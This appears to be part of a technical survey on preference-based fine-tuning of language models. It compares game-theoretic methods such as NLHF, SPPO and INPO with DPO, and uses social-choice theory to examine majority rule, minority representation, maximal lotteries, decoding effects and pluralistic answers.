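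The choice of judge can also change which method seems to account for more of the gain. In the MNPO experiments, with an early GPT-4 Turbo as judge, INPO beat DPO by 1.0 point and MNPO beat INPO by 4.8. With GPT-4.1 the leads were 3.9 and 1.4 points, and with GPT-5-mini they were 2.2 and 1.0. The three methods ranked in the same order under every judge, which is some reassurance.

### Online training and AI feedback

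Other research has studied fresh data without a game. Tsai and colleagues report that Tang and others (2024) compared online training, which keeps sampling from the current policy, with offline training on a fixed dataset. Online training did better, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the data could explain the difference alone. Tang and others concluded that sampling from the current policy was the deciding factor. Lanchantin and others (2025) found that updating the model that generates the samples only once every few training steps worked about as well as fully online training, and that both did much better than offline training.

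These findings make iterative DPO a hard baseline to beat. SPPO, INPO and MNPO all sample new responses at the start of each round, so they should benefit from semi-online training whether or not minimizing their losses solves a game.

Some of the gains may also come from using a stronger model as the teacher. Sharma and others (2024) found that much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning from AI feedback arose because developers had used a weaker model to write the fine-tuning examples than to give the feedback. Fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers did better than the feedback pipelines they studied. Some of DNO's gain may come from the same mismatch, given how much it lost without GPT-4o's answers. Testing this would require fine-tuning the same starting model on those answers, which Tsai and colleagues didn't do. The concern applies less to SPPO, whose only outside help was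 PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that rates responses but doesn't write any.

A good score doesn't require a game or repeated rounds. Tsai and colleagues report that SimPO, an offline relative of DPO, brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter version. SPPO reached 38.8% from the same starting model. SimPO's result makes scores in this range weak evidence that solving a game helps. The two runs weren't matched, so they don't show that SimPO is the better method.

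### Preferences that cycle by design

The best evidence that the game itself helps comes from experiments that build cycles into the preferences. Swamy and colleagues included such preferences in their simulated control tasks, and report that SPO learned more efficiently than methods that fit a reward model and remained robust when preferences were intransitive. But SPO also avoids learning a reward model, which could make it more efficient even on tasks without cycles. The colour experiment of Maura-Rivero and colleagues provides similar evidence from a language model, although it had only three possible answers.

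Neither experiment used ordinary responses to ordinary prompts, and none of the benchmark comparisons above used preferences known to cycle. Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test how DNO handles intransitive preferences. The evidence for the game and the evidence for higher benchmark scores therefore come from different settings.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

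A decisive experiment would use preferences known to cycle and would change only the part of the loss that makes it a game. One could simulate labelers who rank accuracy, warmth and brevity differently, then select prompts where the majority's preferences over common responses form a cycle with no Condorcet winner. The majority margins should be unequal so that a policy can't succeed just by spreading its probability evenly.

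Both policies would train with the same squared loss, and the target for each pair of responses would be proportional to the difference in their win rates. The policy that plays the game would use win rates against the current policy, so a response's score would change during training. The other would use win rates against the starting policy throughout, which gives each response a fixed score, like a reward. The policies differ after the first round, so they can't train on identical samples, but they should have the same prompts and the same numbers of samples, comparisons, training steps and tuning runs. Both also need a pull towards a reference policy, as in INPO, because otherwise the policy that plays the game may circle and end up no closer to the equilibrium.

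The right measure is exploitability under the panel's preferences, not win rate against fixed answers. In an equal cycle of two-thirds majorities, a policy that always gives the same response has an exploitability of 1/6, while the Nash policy has zero. If every test prompt has such a cycle, 36 prompts are enough to make this difference twice its standard error. If only one prompt in a hundred does, about 360,000 are needed. At that rate, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would almost certainly be too few to detect the game's benefit, even if the benchmark measured exploitability.

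The experiment should also include prompts without cycles, where one response is the Condorcet winner and has the highest average win rate. A policy trained only against a fixed opponent may stop improving once it wins nearly every comparison, as may have happened in the summarization experiment of Munos and colleagues. That problem would appear on both kinds of prompts, so an advantage that appears only on the cyclic prompts would have to come from the game.

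Computing time is not a serious obstacle. Tsai and colleagues' three-round DNO runs each took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs, so ten runs for each of the two policies would take about a month on the same hardware.

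## Majority rule and minority rater groups

Even a policy that solves the preference game exactly can ignore almost half of the labelers. Suppose 51% of them always prefer response y₁ to every other response, and the remaining 49% prefer y₂. Then y₁ is the Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty the Nash policy produces it every time. The result is the same whether the 49% find y₁ slightly worse than y₂ or deeply offensive, because a comparison records only which response the labeler picked.

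RLHF without a penalty does the same when there are only these two responses. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that such a policy doesn't represent the people who supplied the preferences, and that a tiny change in opinion can reverse it.

A KL penalty softens this effect. In the earlier example with a uniform μ and τ = 0.25, the regularized Nash policy stayed close to the labelers' split unless that split was very lopsided. But the minority's share depends on the reference policy. If μ produces y₂ only 1% of the time, the regularized policy also produces it about 1% of the time, although 49% of the labelers want it.

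### What mixing does for a minority

Liu and colleagues claim that NLHF can preserve minority preferences "without explicit regularization". They base this on the theorem that, without ties, the Nash policy is mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and on their estimate of how rarely a Condorcet winner exists under random rankings. They count a policy as avoiding collapse if it gives at least two responses a positive probability, regardless of who likes those responses or how many people do.

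If raters form two factions and everyone in a faction has the same ranking, the larger faction has a majority on every pair that the two disagree about, so its favourite is the Condorcet winner. Unless the factions are exactly equal in size, the policy always chooses that favourite, whatever the smaller faction prefers.

With three factions it can mix, but not in proportion to their sizes:

| Faction | Share of labelers | Ranking | Probability of its favourite |
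|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | A-B-C | 60% |
| 2 | 35% | B-C-A | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | C-A-B | 30% |

The smallest faction gets its favourite three times as often as the second largest. By the three-cycle formula, each response's probability here is one minus twice the share of the faction that ranks it second. If faction 3 swaps its second and third choices, ranking the responses C-B-A, every faction keeps the same favourite. But B then beats A with 55% support and C with 80%, so B's probability rises from 10% to 100%.

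A policy that mixes responses can also leave out the first choice of a large minority. Suppose 40% of labelers rank D first and the other 60% rank it last. Each group splits evenly between the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B for the other three responses. There is no Condorcet winner, and the policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each. D never appears, although twice as many labelers rank it first as any other response. A defender of majority rule can correctly reply that 60% of labelers prefer any of the other three to D, but then the mixing reflects a disagreement within the majority and does nothing for the 40%.

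Kim and colleagues state proportionality as an axiom. If a share w of labelers rank a response first, the policy must give that response a probability of at least αw, where 0 < α ≤ 1. If α = 1, the probabilities must equal the shares. Kim and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries violate the axiom for every α. Because α can depend on the population, the weakest version requires only that every response someone ranks first has a positive probability, and the 51% case violates even that.

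They add a second axiom to limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Whatever a group with share w of the population reports, the probability of its favourite must not exceed γw + 1 − γ, for some fixed γ > 0. This limit is below 1 for any group smaller than the whole population, so a 51% majority that reports honestly and gets its favourite with certainty also breaks it. The axiom therefore excludes majority rule as well as manipulation, and someone who accepts majority rule has no reason to accept the axiom.

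### Why a different payoff doesn't help

If the Nash policy isn't proportional, one could try to change the payoff until it is. Shi and colleagues prove that this fails even when a Bradley–Terry reward describes the labelers perfectly. Their target in that case is a policy that Xiao and others proposed in 2024, the preference-matching policy:

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), with the sum over all responses y′.

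For two responses, it gives each a probability equal to the share of labelers who prefer that response. For more than two, the ratio of any two responses' probabilities equals the odds that a labeler prefers the first to the second.

Shi and colleagues look for a payoff that makes the target policy π* the only equilibrium policy, whatever π* is. They require the payoff of response i against response j to be f(π*ᵢ/π*ⱼ) for a smooth function f, and the payoff of any response against itself to be a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on π* or on the number of responses, n. Under Bradley–Terry, a pairwise preference depends only on this ratio, so these conditions cover every smooth function of P(y ≻ y′).

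The proof starts from the fact that if π* uses every response and is the only solution, it must get the same payoff against every response the opponent could give. Moving a little probability between two responses, and requiring this to remain true, shows that f(x) + x f′(x) is constant. Hence f(x) = a/x + b for some constants a and b. The payoff of π* against response j is then

b + (C + (n − 1)a − b) π*ⱼ.

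This is the same for every j only if b = C + (n − 1)a. Since a, b and C can't change with n, a must be zero. But then every payoff equals C and every policy is an equilibrium, so π* isn't the only one.

The restriction on n is essential. If the payoff may depend on n, one can set it to −π*ⱼ/π*ᵢ for different responses and n − 1 for identical ones. In the 51% case, the first player gets 1 for giving the same response as the opponent, −0.96 for y₁ against y₂, and −1.04 for y₂ against y₁. This is close to matching pennies, and the first player's equilibrium policy is 51–49. Shi and colleagues rule out such payoffs as impractical because n is enormous and unknown for a language model. In a game among a few dozen sampled responses, n is known, but one can then compute the matching probabilities directly from the odds, without a game.

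The theorem also doesn't cover games with a penalty (regularized games), which Shi and colleagues list as an open problem. For Bradley–Terry preferences, adding a penalty makes matching possible. With log-odds as the payoff, each player faces an ordinary RLHF problem, whose solution for a uniform μ and τ = 1 is exactly π*. So the theorem rules out matching only when there is no penalty.

### Rules that give minorities a share

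Several other rules do more for minorities, though not all of them help in the 51% case. They also differ in the data they require:

| Rule | Probability of y₂ when 49% prefer it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0 | Pairwise preferences |
| Random dictatorship | 49% | Each labeler's favourite |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | Above 0, ideally 49% | Pairwise preferences |
| MaxMin-RLHF, with equal stakes | 50% | Group labels, or several comparisons per person |
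| Preference matching | 49% | A Bradley–Terry reward |
| Maximal lottery-lottery | 0 | How people compare lotteries |

Random dictatorship is exactly proportional, but no method can compute it from pairwise preferences. Suppose half the labelers rank three responses A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A. Every pair is tied, just as it would be if half ranked them B-A-C and half C-A-B. The pairwise data are identical, but random dictatorship chooses A or C in the first population and B or C in the second.

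Random dictatorship also rarely selects a compromise that few people rank first. Suppose 49% of raters rank A-B-C, 49% rank C-B-A, and 2% put B first. B beats each of the others with 51%, so the maximal lottery always selects it, and nearly everyone gets their second choice. Random dictatorship selects B only 2% of the time and gives each large faction its last choice 49% of the time. If each rater finds B almost as good as their favourite, majority rule is clearly better. Random dictatorship also lets a 1% faction that wants something dangerous decide the outcome 1% of the time.

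Kim and colleagues try to approximate proportional shares from pairwise preferences alone. Their method finds which first-choice shares are compatible with the data, then builds a policy close to them. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it in each comparison, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest win rate. In the table of three factions, the lowest win rates of A, B and C are 45%, 35% and 20%. These limits add up to 100%, as the shares must, so they are the exact shares. In the tied populations above, each limit is 50%, and the data leave the shares largely undetermined.

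Kim and colleagues' method does not always produce the Condorcet winner, but it satisfies monotonicity, which maximal lotteries violate. They also offer a softmax version that lets developers trade proportionality against choosing the Condorcet winner. A harder problem for language models is that the proportionality axiom considers only first choices. With so many possible responses, hardly any two labelers would have exactly the same favourite, so someone has to decide which responses count as the same before a group's share can be defined.

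MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and others proposed in 2024, maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, which requires a separate reward model for each group. Kim and colleagues say that such methods generally assume developers know who belongs to which group. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe MaxMin-RLHF as clustering users by their preferences, which could replace explicit labels. But they note that clustering is hopeless if users are anonymous and may each provide only one comparison. Developers need at least a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

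The maximin rule ignores group size. If each of two groups values its favourite response at 1 and the alternative at 0, the rule gives each response half the time, whether the split is 51–49 or 99–1. The result also depends on the zero point of each group's reward scale, which comparisons can't reveal because they determine a Bradley–Terry reward only up to an added constant. Lowering one group's rewards by 0.5 makes that group look worse off and raises its favourite's probability from 50% to 75%. Developers have to choose these zero points, and their choice partly determines how often each response is given.

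Preference matching avoids group labels by assuming a single reward. Xiao and others achieve it in RLHF by changing the penalty to reward entropy instead of closeness to μ. However, matching is vulnerable to clones, as in the "cat", "dog" and "feline" example. It can also produce mostly nonsense. If only one possible token sequence in 10²⁰⁰ makes sense, sensible responses need a reward about 460 higher than nonsense to appear even half the time. Any practical version therefore has to limit which responses count. Shi and colleagues add that nobody knows how to define the matching policy when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

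### Letting factions trade

In 2022 the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed "maximal lottery-lotteries", which apply the maximal lottery to lotteries instead of single options. Each player offers a lottery, and each voter supports the one that gives them the higher expected utility. The solution is a probability distribution over lotteries that no other such distribution beats on average. One draws a lottery from this distribution, then draws the response from that lottery.

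This lets factions make deals. Suppose factions of 45%, 35% and 20% care only about their favourites, A, B and C. The ordinary maximal lottery always produces A, because A has more supporters than either rival and everyone else is indifferent. But always producing A loses to a lottery that gives B and C half each, which 55% of people prefer. That lottery loses to one that gives A 40% and C 60%. Any lottery can be beaten by taking probability from one faction's favourite and dividing it between the other two.

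One solution draws the lottery so that each response's probability is spread uniformly between zero and twice its faction's share. Consider a rival lottery that gives the three responses probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃. A faction of size w prefers the rival with probability at most m/(2w), where m is the rival's probability for its favourite. The rival's expected support is therefore at most

(m₁ + m₂ + m₃)/2 = 1/2.

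On average, this solution gives A 45%, B 35% and C 20%, equal to the factions' shares of the voters. The construction works whenever no faction has more than half the voters. A faction with 51% can reject every deal, and its favourite always wins. Lottery-lotteries therefore help minorities when there is no majority bloc, but not in the case that opened this section.

They also depend on how people compare lotteries, which preference datasets don't record. Existence is also harder to establish, because there are infinitely many lotteries, so von Neumann's theorem for finite games doesn't directly apply.

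### The case for majority rule

The simplest defence of majority rule is that everyone's preference should count equally. If 80% of labelers prefer one response and 20% prefer another, always producing the majority's response satisfies 80% of them, while a proportional policy, which produces each response as often as labelers prefer it, satisfies only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average. If nothing is known about how strongly either group feels, there is no reason to give one person's preference more weight than another's, so always producing the majority's response gives the highest expected average utility.

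Besides symmetry, the argument needs the premise that a policy should satisfy as many people as possible on each prompt, because random dictatorship also treats everyone alike, giving each person the same chance to decide. Whether this premise is acceptable depends on who loses. If a different 49% loses each time, everyone gets their way on about 51% of prompts, slightly more than under a proportional policy, but if the same 49% always loses, they never get their way. The two situations look the same in a dataset without labeler identities, though they call for different policies.

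Gölz and colleagues give a more surprising defence, which allows some people to care much more than others. In their model, each person assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

The parameter β measures how reliably differences in utility determine choices. At β = 0, people choose at random, and as β grows, they almost always choose the response they value more. The distortion of a method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over all populations. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of NLHF is at most

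(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which they write as (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as β grows. If people choose their least valued response over their most valued one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. NLHF then achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

The bound follows from the logistic curve lying between two straight lines over the relevant range. This makes the average margin of one policy over another at most β(U/4 − ℓU′), where U and U′ are the average utilities of the first and second policies and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. The Nash policy doesn't lose to the policy with the highest average utility, so its margin against that policy is at least zero. Therefore U/4 ≥ ℓU′, and U′/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the bound.

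The bound also holds with a KL penalty, if one compares the Nash policy only with policies that are no further from μ than it is. RLHF's distortion is worse. It is at least about β for large β without a penalty, and it can grow exponentially in β when the policy has to stay close to μ.

No method can guarantee a lower distortion than NLHF if each person provides only one comparison and there are many responses. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population with a small minority that has a strong preference. At β = 4.6, for example, suppose 2.3% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every pair is tied. The minority's favourite has 2.34 times the average utility of any other response, but nothing in the data identifies it. With several comparisons per person, a method could look for people whose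 choices fit together, so the general limit no longer applies. It still applies to any method that, like NLHF, gives a response a probability of at most 1/n if it loses to all n − 1 others.

NLHF can do this well without measuring intensity because, in the model, people who barely care choose almost at random. Suppose 51% value y₁ at 0.01 and y₂ at 0, while 49% value y₂ at 1 and y₁ at 0. At β = 4.6, y₁ wins 27% of comparisons, so the Nash policy produces y₂, the response the 49% strongly prefer. If the 51% picked y₁ every time, the policy would produce y₁, and average utility would be 0.005 instead of 0.49. The guarantee depends on weak preferences producing noisy choices. This assumption is doubtful for visible differences such as length or formatting, which labelers can judge consistently even when they care little about them.

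Gölz and colleagues also caution that average utility doesn't measure fairness, and they call a high average necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population. In the 51% case, if everyone values their favourite response at 1 and the other at 0, always producing y₁ maximises average utility but leaves 49% of people with a utility of 0.

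## Whether a model's outputs should follow a collective lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a language model's policy should be the maximal lottery for the preferences people supply for its training. For each prompt, a policy is a probability distribution over responses. A probabilistic voting rule turns people's preferences into such a distribution, so training a policy on preferences amounts to choosing a voting rule. They argue that the maximal lottery is the best of these rules.

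The first two steps are hard to dispute mathematically. But voting theorists developed lotteries for decisions with a single outcome that everyone has to share. A chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, so a lottery serves a different purpose there.

### One draw for everyone or one for each user

An election decided by lottery makes one draw for everyone, but a model draws again for each user, so the lottery ends up dividing the answers among users. If a million people ask the question on which the preferences of three equal groups of labelers form a cycle, each answer goes to about 333,000 of them, and chance typically shifts these counts by only about 500.

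Ma and colleagues defend the uniform policy in this cycle because it treats the three groups symmetrically, while any fixed answer arbitrarily favours one. That is true, but the lottery doesn't satisfy more people. If the model always answers A, a third of users get their first choice, a third their second and a third their last. With a fresh draw for each user, the totals are the same. The only difference is that luck, rather than group membership, decides who gets what.

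Whether that is an improvement depends on whether fairness is judged before or after the draw. Ex ante fairness concerns people's expected results, while ex post fairness has to hold for every possible result of the draw (*Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, 2026). The uniform lottery is fair to the three groups ex ante. Ex post, a single draw for everyone gives one whole group its last choice. Separate draws spread the bad luck evenly over the groups, but that doesn't help a user who asks once and gets their last choice. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (2023) looks for randomized methods that satisfy both kinds of fairness when voters elect a committee. A committee has several seats, so each possible result can include something for different groups, but a single short answer has room for only one option.

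Separate draws also make the model inconsistent. In the equal cycle, two users who type the same prompt get different answers two thirds of the time. This matters little for a poem, but it is a serious defect in a tool that advises officials on benefit claims, because two applicants with identical circumstances could get different decisions. A developer could restore consistency by making one draw and keeping it for a month, but then one group would get its last choice for the whole month.

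The case for many draws is stronger when a system's decisions affect people other than the user. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study systems that make decisions such as who receives a kidney or donated food. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome. One could pick a person at random and let that person's ideal model make every decision. They prove that a single randomizing model can have the same expected effect on everyone, either exactly or as closely as one likes. But the single draw is riskier, because it might give a person with extreme views control of every decision. Randomizing separately over thousands of decisions gives everyone something close to the expected effect.

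### Probabilities as shares of time

Brandl and colleagues point out that a lottery's probabilities can be shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget, as well as the odds in a single gamble. *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation* (2020) gives the example of two people who want opposite outcomes. They can toss a coin, give each outcome half the time, or, if the occasion recurs, use each outcome on half of the occasions. A model that answers the same question many times is closest to the recurring case.

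Brandl and Brandt describe a process that produces a maximal lottery as a long-run frequency, without anyone computing it. An urn contains many balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, which becomes the decision for that round. The voter relabels the other ball with this option and puts both back. Occasionally, someone draws a ball and gives it a random label, because otherwise all options but one would eventually disappear. Brandl and Brandt prove that, with enough balls and sufficiently rare random relabelling, the shares of rounds won by each option come as close as one likes to a maximal lottery.

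They simulated this with 50 balls and 900 voters whose preferences had a Condorcet winner. From round 177 on, at least 45 of the balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds, and by then only 160 voters had been consulted. They used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds to simulate an equal cycle, which is harder. They warn that over a limited number of rounds the process may often choose a poor option, even one that every voter ranks below some other option.

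Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest a process like this for keeping a model up to date as opinions change, since voters can come and go. In the urn process a random voter chooses for everyone, but a chatbot could show each user two samples and let that user keep the one they prefer. Brandl and Brandt's formula for the winning option implies that, if the samples come from a maximal lottery and the users have the same preferences as the voters, each answer's overall share stays the same, but the answers go to people who like them more. In the equal cycle, a user gets their last choice only if both samples are that response, which happens one time in nine instead of one in three.

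### What decoding does to the lottery

Users see text selected by a decoding procedure, which often changes the policy's probabilities. The most common setting is the temperature T. The procedure raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a T below 1 shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely.

In the earlier cycle with majorities of 65% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 55% for C over A, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. If each response is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 29%, 7% and 64%. At a temperature of zero the model always answers C, so the trained mixture is lost and a rival that always answers B beats it 60% of the time.

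With longer responses, the effect of temperature also depends on wording. Suppose three opinions should each appear a third of the time. The first always starts with the same token, while the other two each start with one of ten equally likely tokens, and no two opinions share a starting token. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the first opinion's probability from 33% to 83%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

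Best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, is just as destructive to the lottery. Suppose three responses form a cycle and the model produces each a third of the time. If the reward ranks them in any fixed order, the top one appears among eight samples 96% of the time, so the system nearly always returns it. The Best-of-Nash method of Hosseini and colleagues avoids this because it draws from the equilibrium among the samples.

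None of this refutes the argument for lotteries, because one can treat the decoder as part of the policy and require the combined system to follow the lottery. But developers then have to keep the decoding settings fixed too.

A different policy is needed when the user can choose from several samples. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study how often a user will prefer the best of k samples to a single response from any rival policy. The Nash policy is optimal for k = 1, but drawing more samples from it may barely help. If 51% of people prefer y₁ and 49% prefer y₂, the unpenalized Nash policy always returns y₁, so ten samples would all be the same.

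The alternative is a game in which k + 1 players each produce one response and a random user picks the best. If all players use the same policy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1). At equilibrium no player can do better by switching policies, so a rival response beats k samples from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The k samples therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time, which is 67% for two samples and 90% for nine. No method can guarantee more, because if there are a great many responses and people's rankings are completely random, a rival's response is the best of k + 1 with probability very close to 1/(k + 1).

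For the 51–49 split and two samples, this game gives y₁ a probability of 53% and y₂ 47%, if the players split ties evenly. About 75% of users then find their favourite among the two samples, compared with 51% under the Nash policy. A system that always showed one of each would show every user their favourite.

### Answers that contain several views

A written answer can describe several positions at once, whereas the options in most voting examples exclude one another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and others, distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect diverse views. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, a steerable model adopts a particular perspective when asked, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives answers in the same proportions as some population would. The maximal lottery is closest to distributional pluralism, but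 its probabilities can be far from the population's proportions (see the section on minority groups).

The time-share reading, too, suggests an Overton-pluralistic answer for a single response. The divisible good is then the reader's attention, and each view gets part of the page. The maximal lottery's probabilities would be a poor choice for the shares, however, because a view with 51% support would get the whole page.

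Such an answer can also remove the need for a lottery. If an overview, D, is added to the three-group cycle and everyone ranks it just below their favourite, D beats each of the other responses by two to one. That makes D the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always produces it. If everyone ranks D third instead, it loses to each of the others by two to one and never appears. Whether the model should randomize therefore depends on how much people like overviews and whether the responses that labelers compared included one.

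There is little evidence on this. The *Roadmap* says that RLHF may already push models towards Overton pluralism to the extent that users prefer it, and calls for more study. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer answers typically include a few varied perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model directly to give several perspectives, without a separate model to summarize them.

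Overviews have drawbacks too. They take longer to read, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, which is also a contested collective choice. They also don't help when the model has to act. An agent booking one restaurant for a group can't book every restaurant the members want. A lottery makes the most sense in cases like this.

### Adapting to the user

If the model knows what a user wants, it has little reason to draw at random. The preference game already allows for this, because the prompt x can include facts about the user, so that the relevant labelers are people like them. This group shrinks as x becomes more specific. Once it contains only one person with a consistent ranking, there can be no cycle, and the lottery always gives that person's favourite. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that context matters, since an answer that suits a comedy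 show may be wrong at work.

The table compares the options for the equal cycle. The fourth row assumes that the model guesses the user's group correctly 80% of the time and that its mistakes are evenly spread.

| Policy | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Fresh draw from the lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| User picks from two draws | 56% | 33% | 11% |
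| Model guesses the user's group | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| One answer with all three views | Everyone sees it | Everyone sees it | Everyone sees it |

On these numbers, the lottery is the weakest alternative to a fixed answer. It needs no information about the user, but showing two samples doesn't either.

Getting to 80% may be difficult. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, say that a separate model for each user is infeasible because each person supplies so little data. Developers instead describe each user by a few numbers, which they estimate from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalization may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A lottery would sometimes show people a view they don't hold. An overview would too, and it would also tell them that other views exist.

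### Objections to deciding by lot

Some objections apply to any randomized collective choice. Brandl and colleagues concede that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial and that many would see it as a failure of deliberative democracy. But they note that ancient Athens chose officials by lot and regarded this as a mark of democracy. They also cite Zeckhauser, who warned in 1969 that refusing to consider lotteries can lead to results that many people find unfair and perhaps inefficient.

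Defenders of maximal lotteries mainly reply that these lotteries randomize only when there is no clear winner. If half the voters want one option and half want the other, any fixed choice is unfair to somebody. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) starts from the same case with two people. Maximal lotteries treat every situation without a Condorcet winner as a kind of tie, whereas random dictatorship randomizes in almost every election. Fishburn thought that if two lotteries are both acceptable, a random choice between them must be acceptable too. This is persuasive if the options are equally good, but a Condorcet cycle shows only that majorities can't settle the matter. There may be other grounds for choosing, such as how strongly people feel.

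Another worry is that people dislike risk. Brandl and colleagues answer that this matters less for decisions people make often, because good and bad luck average out. Their examples are colleagues choosing where to have lunch every day and an internet radio station choosing songs. They add that repeated draws are fair ex ante after any number of rounds and don't require anyone to remember whose turn it is. A rota is fairer ex post, though. After nine lunches chosen by an equal lottery over three restaurants, a given restaurant has a 2.6% chance of never having been picked, while a rota would have used each one three times.

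Repeated draws even out the risk of a lottery only if the person who bears that risk receives many of them. A language model answers far more often than a group chooses lunch, but its answers are spread across many users. Someone who asks for jokes every day will see the whole mixture over time, while someone who asks only once, about contesting a will, gets a single draw.

Organizations often use voting because people can understand it, but Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues warn that rules with intricate randomization can become too complex to explain to the people affected. In the 65–60–55 cycle, C gets half the probability because A's majority over B is so large, and a user who received C could reasonably find this baffling.

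A collective lottery also depends on whose preferences are counted. The axioms that single out maximal lotteries take the electorate as given. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives an example in which two language groups compare three models. In one group, a single model beats both others, and in the other the three form a cycle. The lottery for the combined population can change considerably with the mix of the two groups, even when no majority reverses. The paper's remedy is to choose a lottery with the best worst case over a range of plausible mixes. Policies face the same problem in practice, because a chatbot's users change from month to month and may differ from its labelers.

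### Taste, values and facts

How much a random draw costs depends heavily on the kind of question.

Naming a grey cat is a question of taste. If preferences among Misty, Ash and Smokey follow the 65–60–55 cycle of A, B and C, then of 30 people who ask for a name, about 10 are told Misty, 5 Ash and 15 Smokey. This harms nobody, and anyone who dislikes the name can ask again. Variety is even a benefit here. Halpern and colleagues say that sampling from a mixture of policies counters the tendency of aligned models to recycle a few high-reward responses, which is especially useful in creative work. But a maximal lottery doesn't reliably produce variety. If Smokey narrowly beat every other name, all 30 people would be told Smokey, unless a KL penalty kept some of the mixing.

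Contested questions of values, such as "Should assisted dying be legal?", are different. If the only answers available are "yes" and "no", the maximal lottery gives everyone the majority's view. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) sorts answers to such questions into "yes", "no" and "both", and adding "both" can change the result. Suppose 45% of people rank the answers yes-both-no, 40% rank them no-both-yes, and the remaining 15% put "both" first and split evenly on the rest. "Yes" beats "no" with 52.5%, but "both" beats "yes" with 55% and "no" with 60%, so the lottery now always gives the balanced answer.

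If the three options did form a cycle, a random draw would give some users only the case for legalization and others only the case against it, with no sign that the model might have argued the opposite. The proportions of each answer might be fair to the two camps, but these readers would be worse informed than if they had read both arguments. An overview is usually better for this kind of question, and a user who wants the strongest case for one side can ask for it.

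The argument for a lottery mostly fails for questions of fact, because labelers with a mistaken belief have no claim to a share of the answers. For example, taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. If some labelers prefer the answer that the combination is safe, and the model gives that answer to a sixth of users, those users may come to harm.

Labelers' votes on a factual question are better treated as evidence. If each of 101 labelers independently has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time, while a model that answers in proportion to their votes is right only 60% of the time. With two possible answers, the maximal lottery follows the majority, so it does well here, but it does badly if most labelers share a misconception or if votes on three answers form a cycle by chance. In an equal cycle, a model that follows the lottery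 would be right at most a third of the time, and it would state each answer with the same confidence. When the answer is uncertain, a model should give the most probable one and state the uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues accept part of this distinction, since they worry most about models collapsing to a single response when prompts ask for opinions rather than facts. But a preference model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of prompt, and many prompts are a mix of both. The ibuprofen question has one correct answer, but that answer can be blunt or gentle, two lines long or a page. A lottery over those versions would do no harm, provided something other than the vote had already ruled out false answers.
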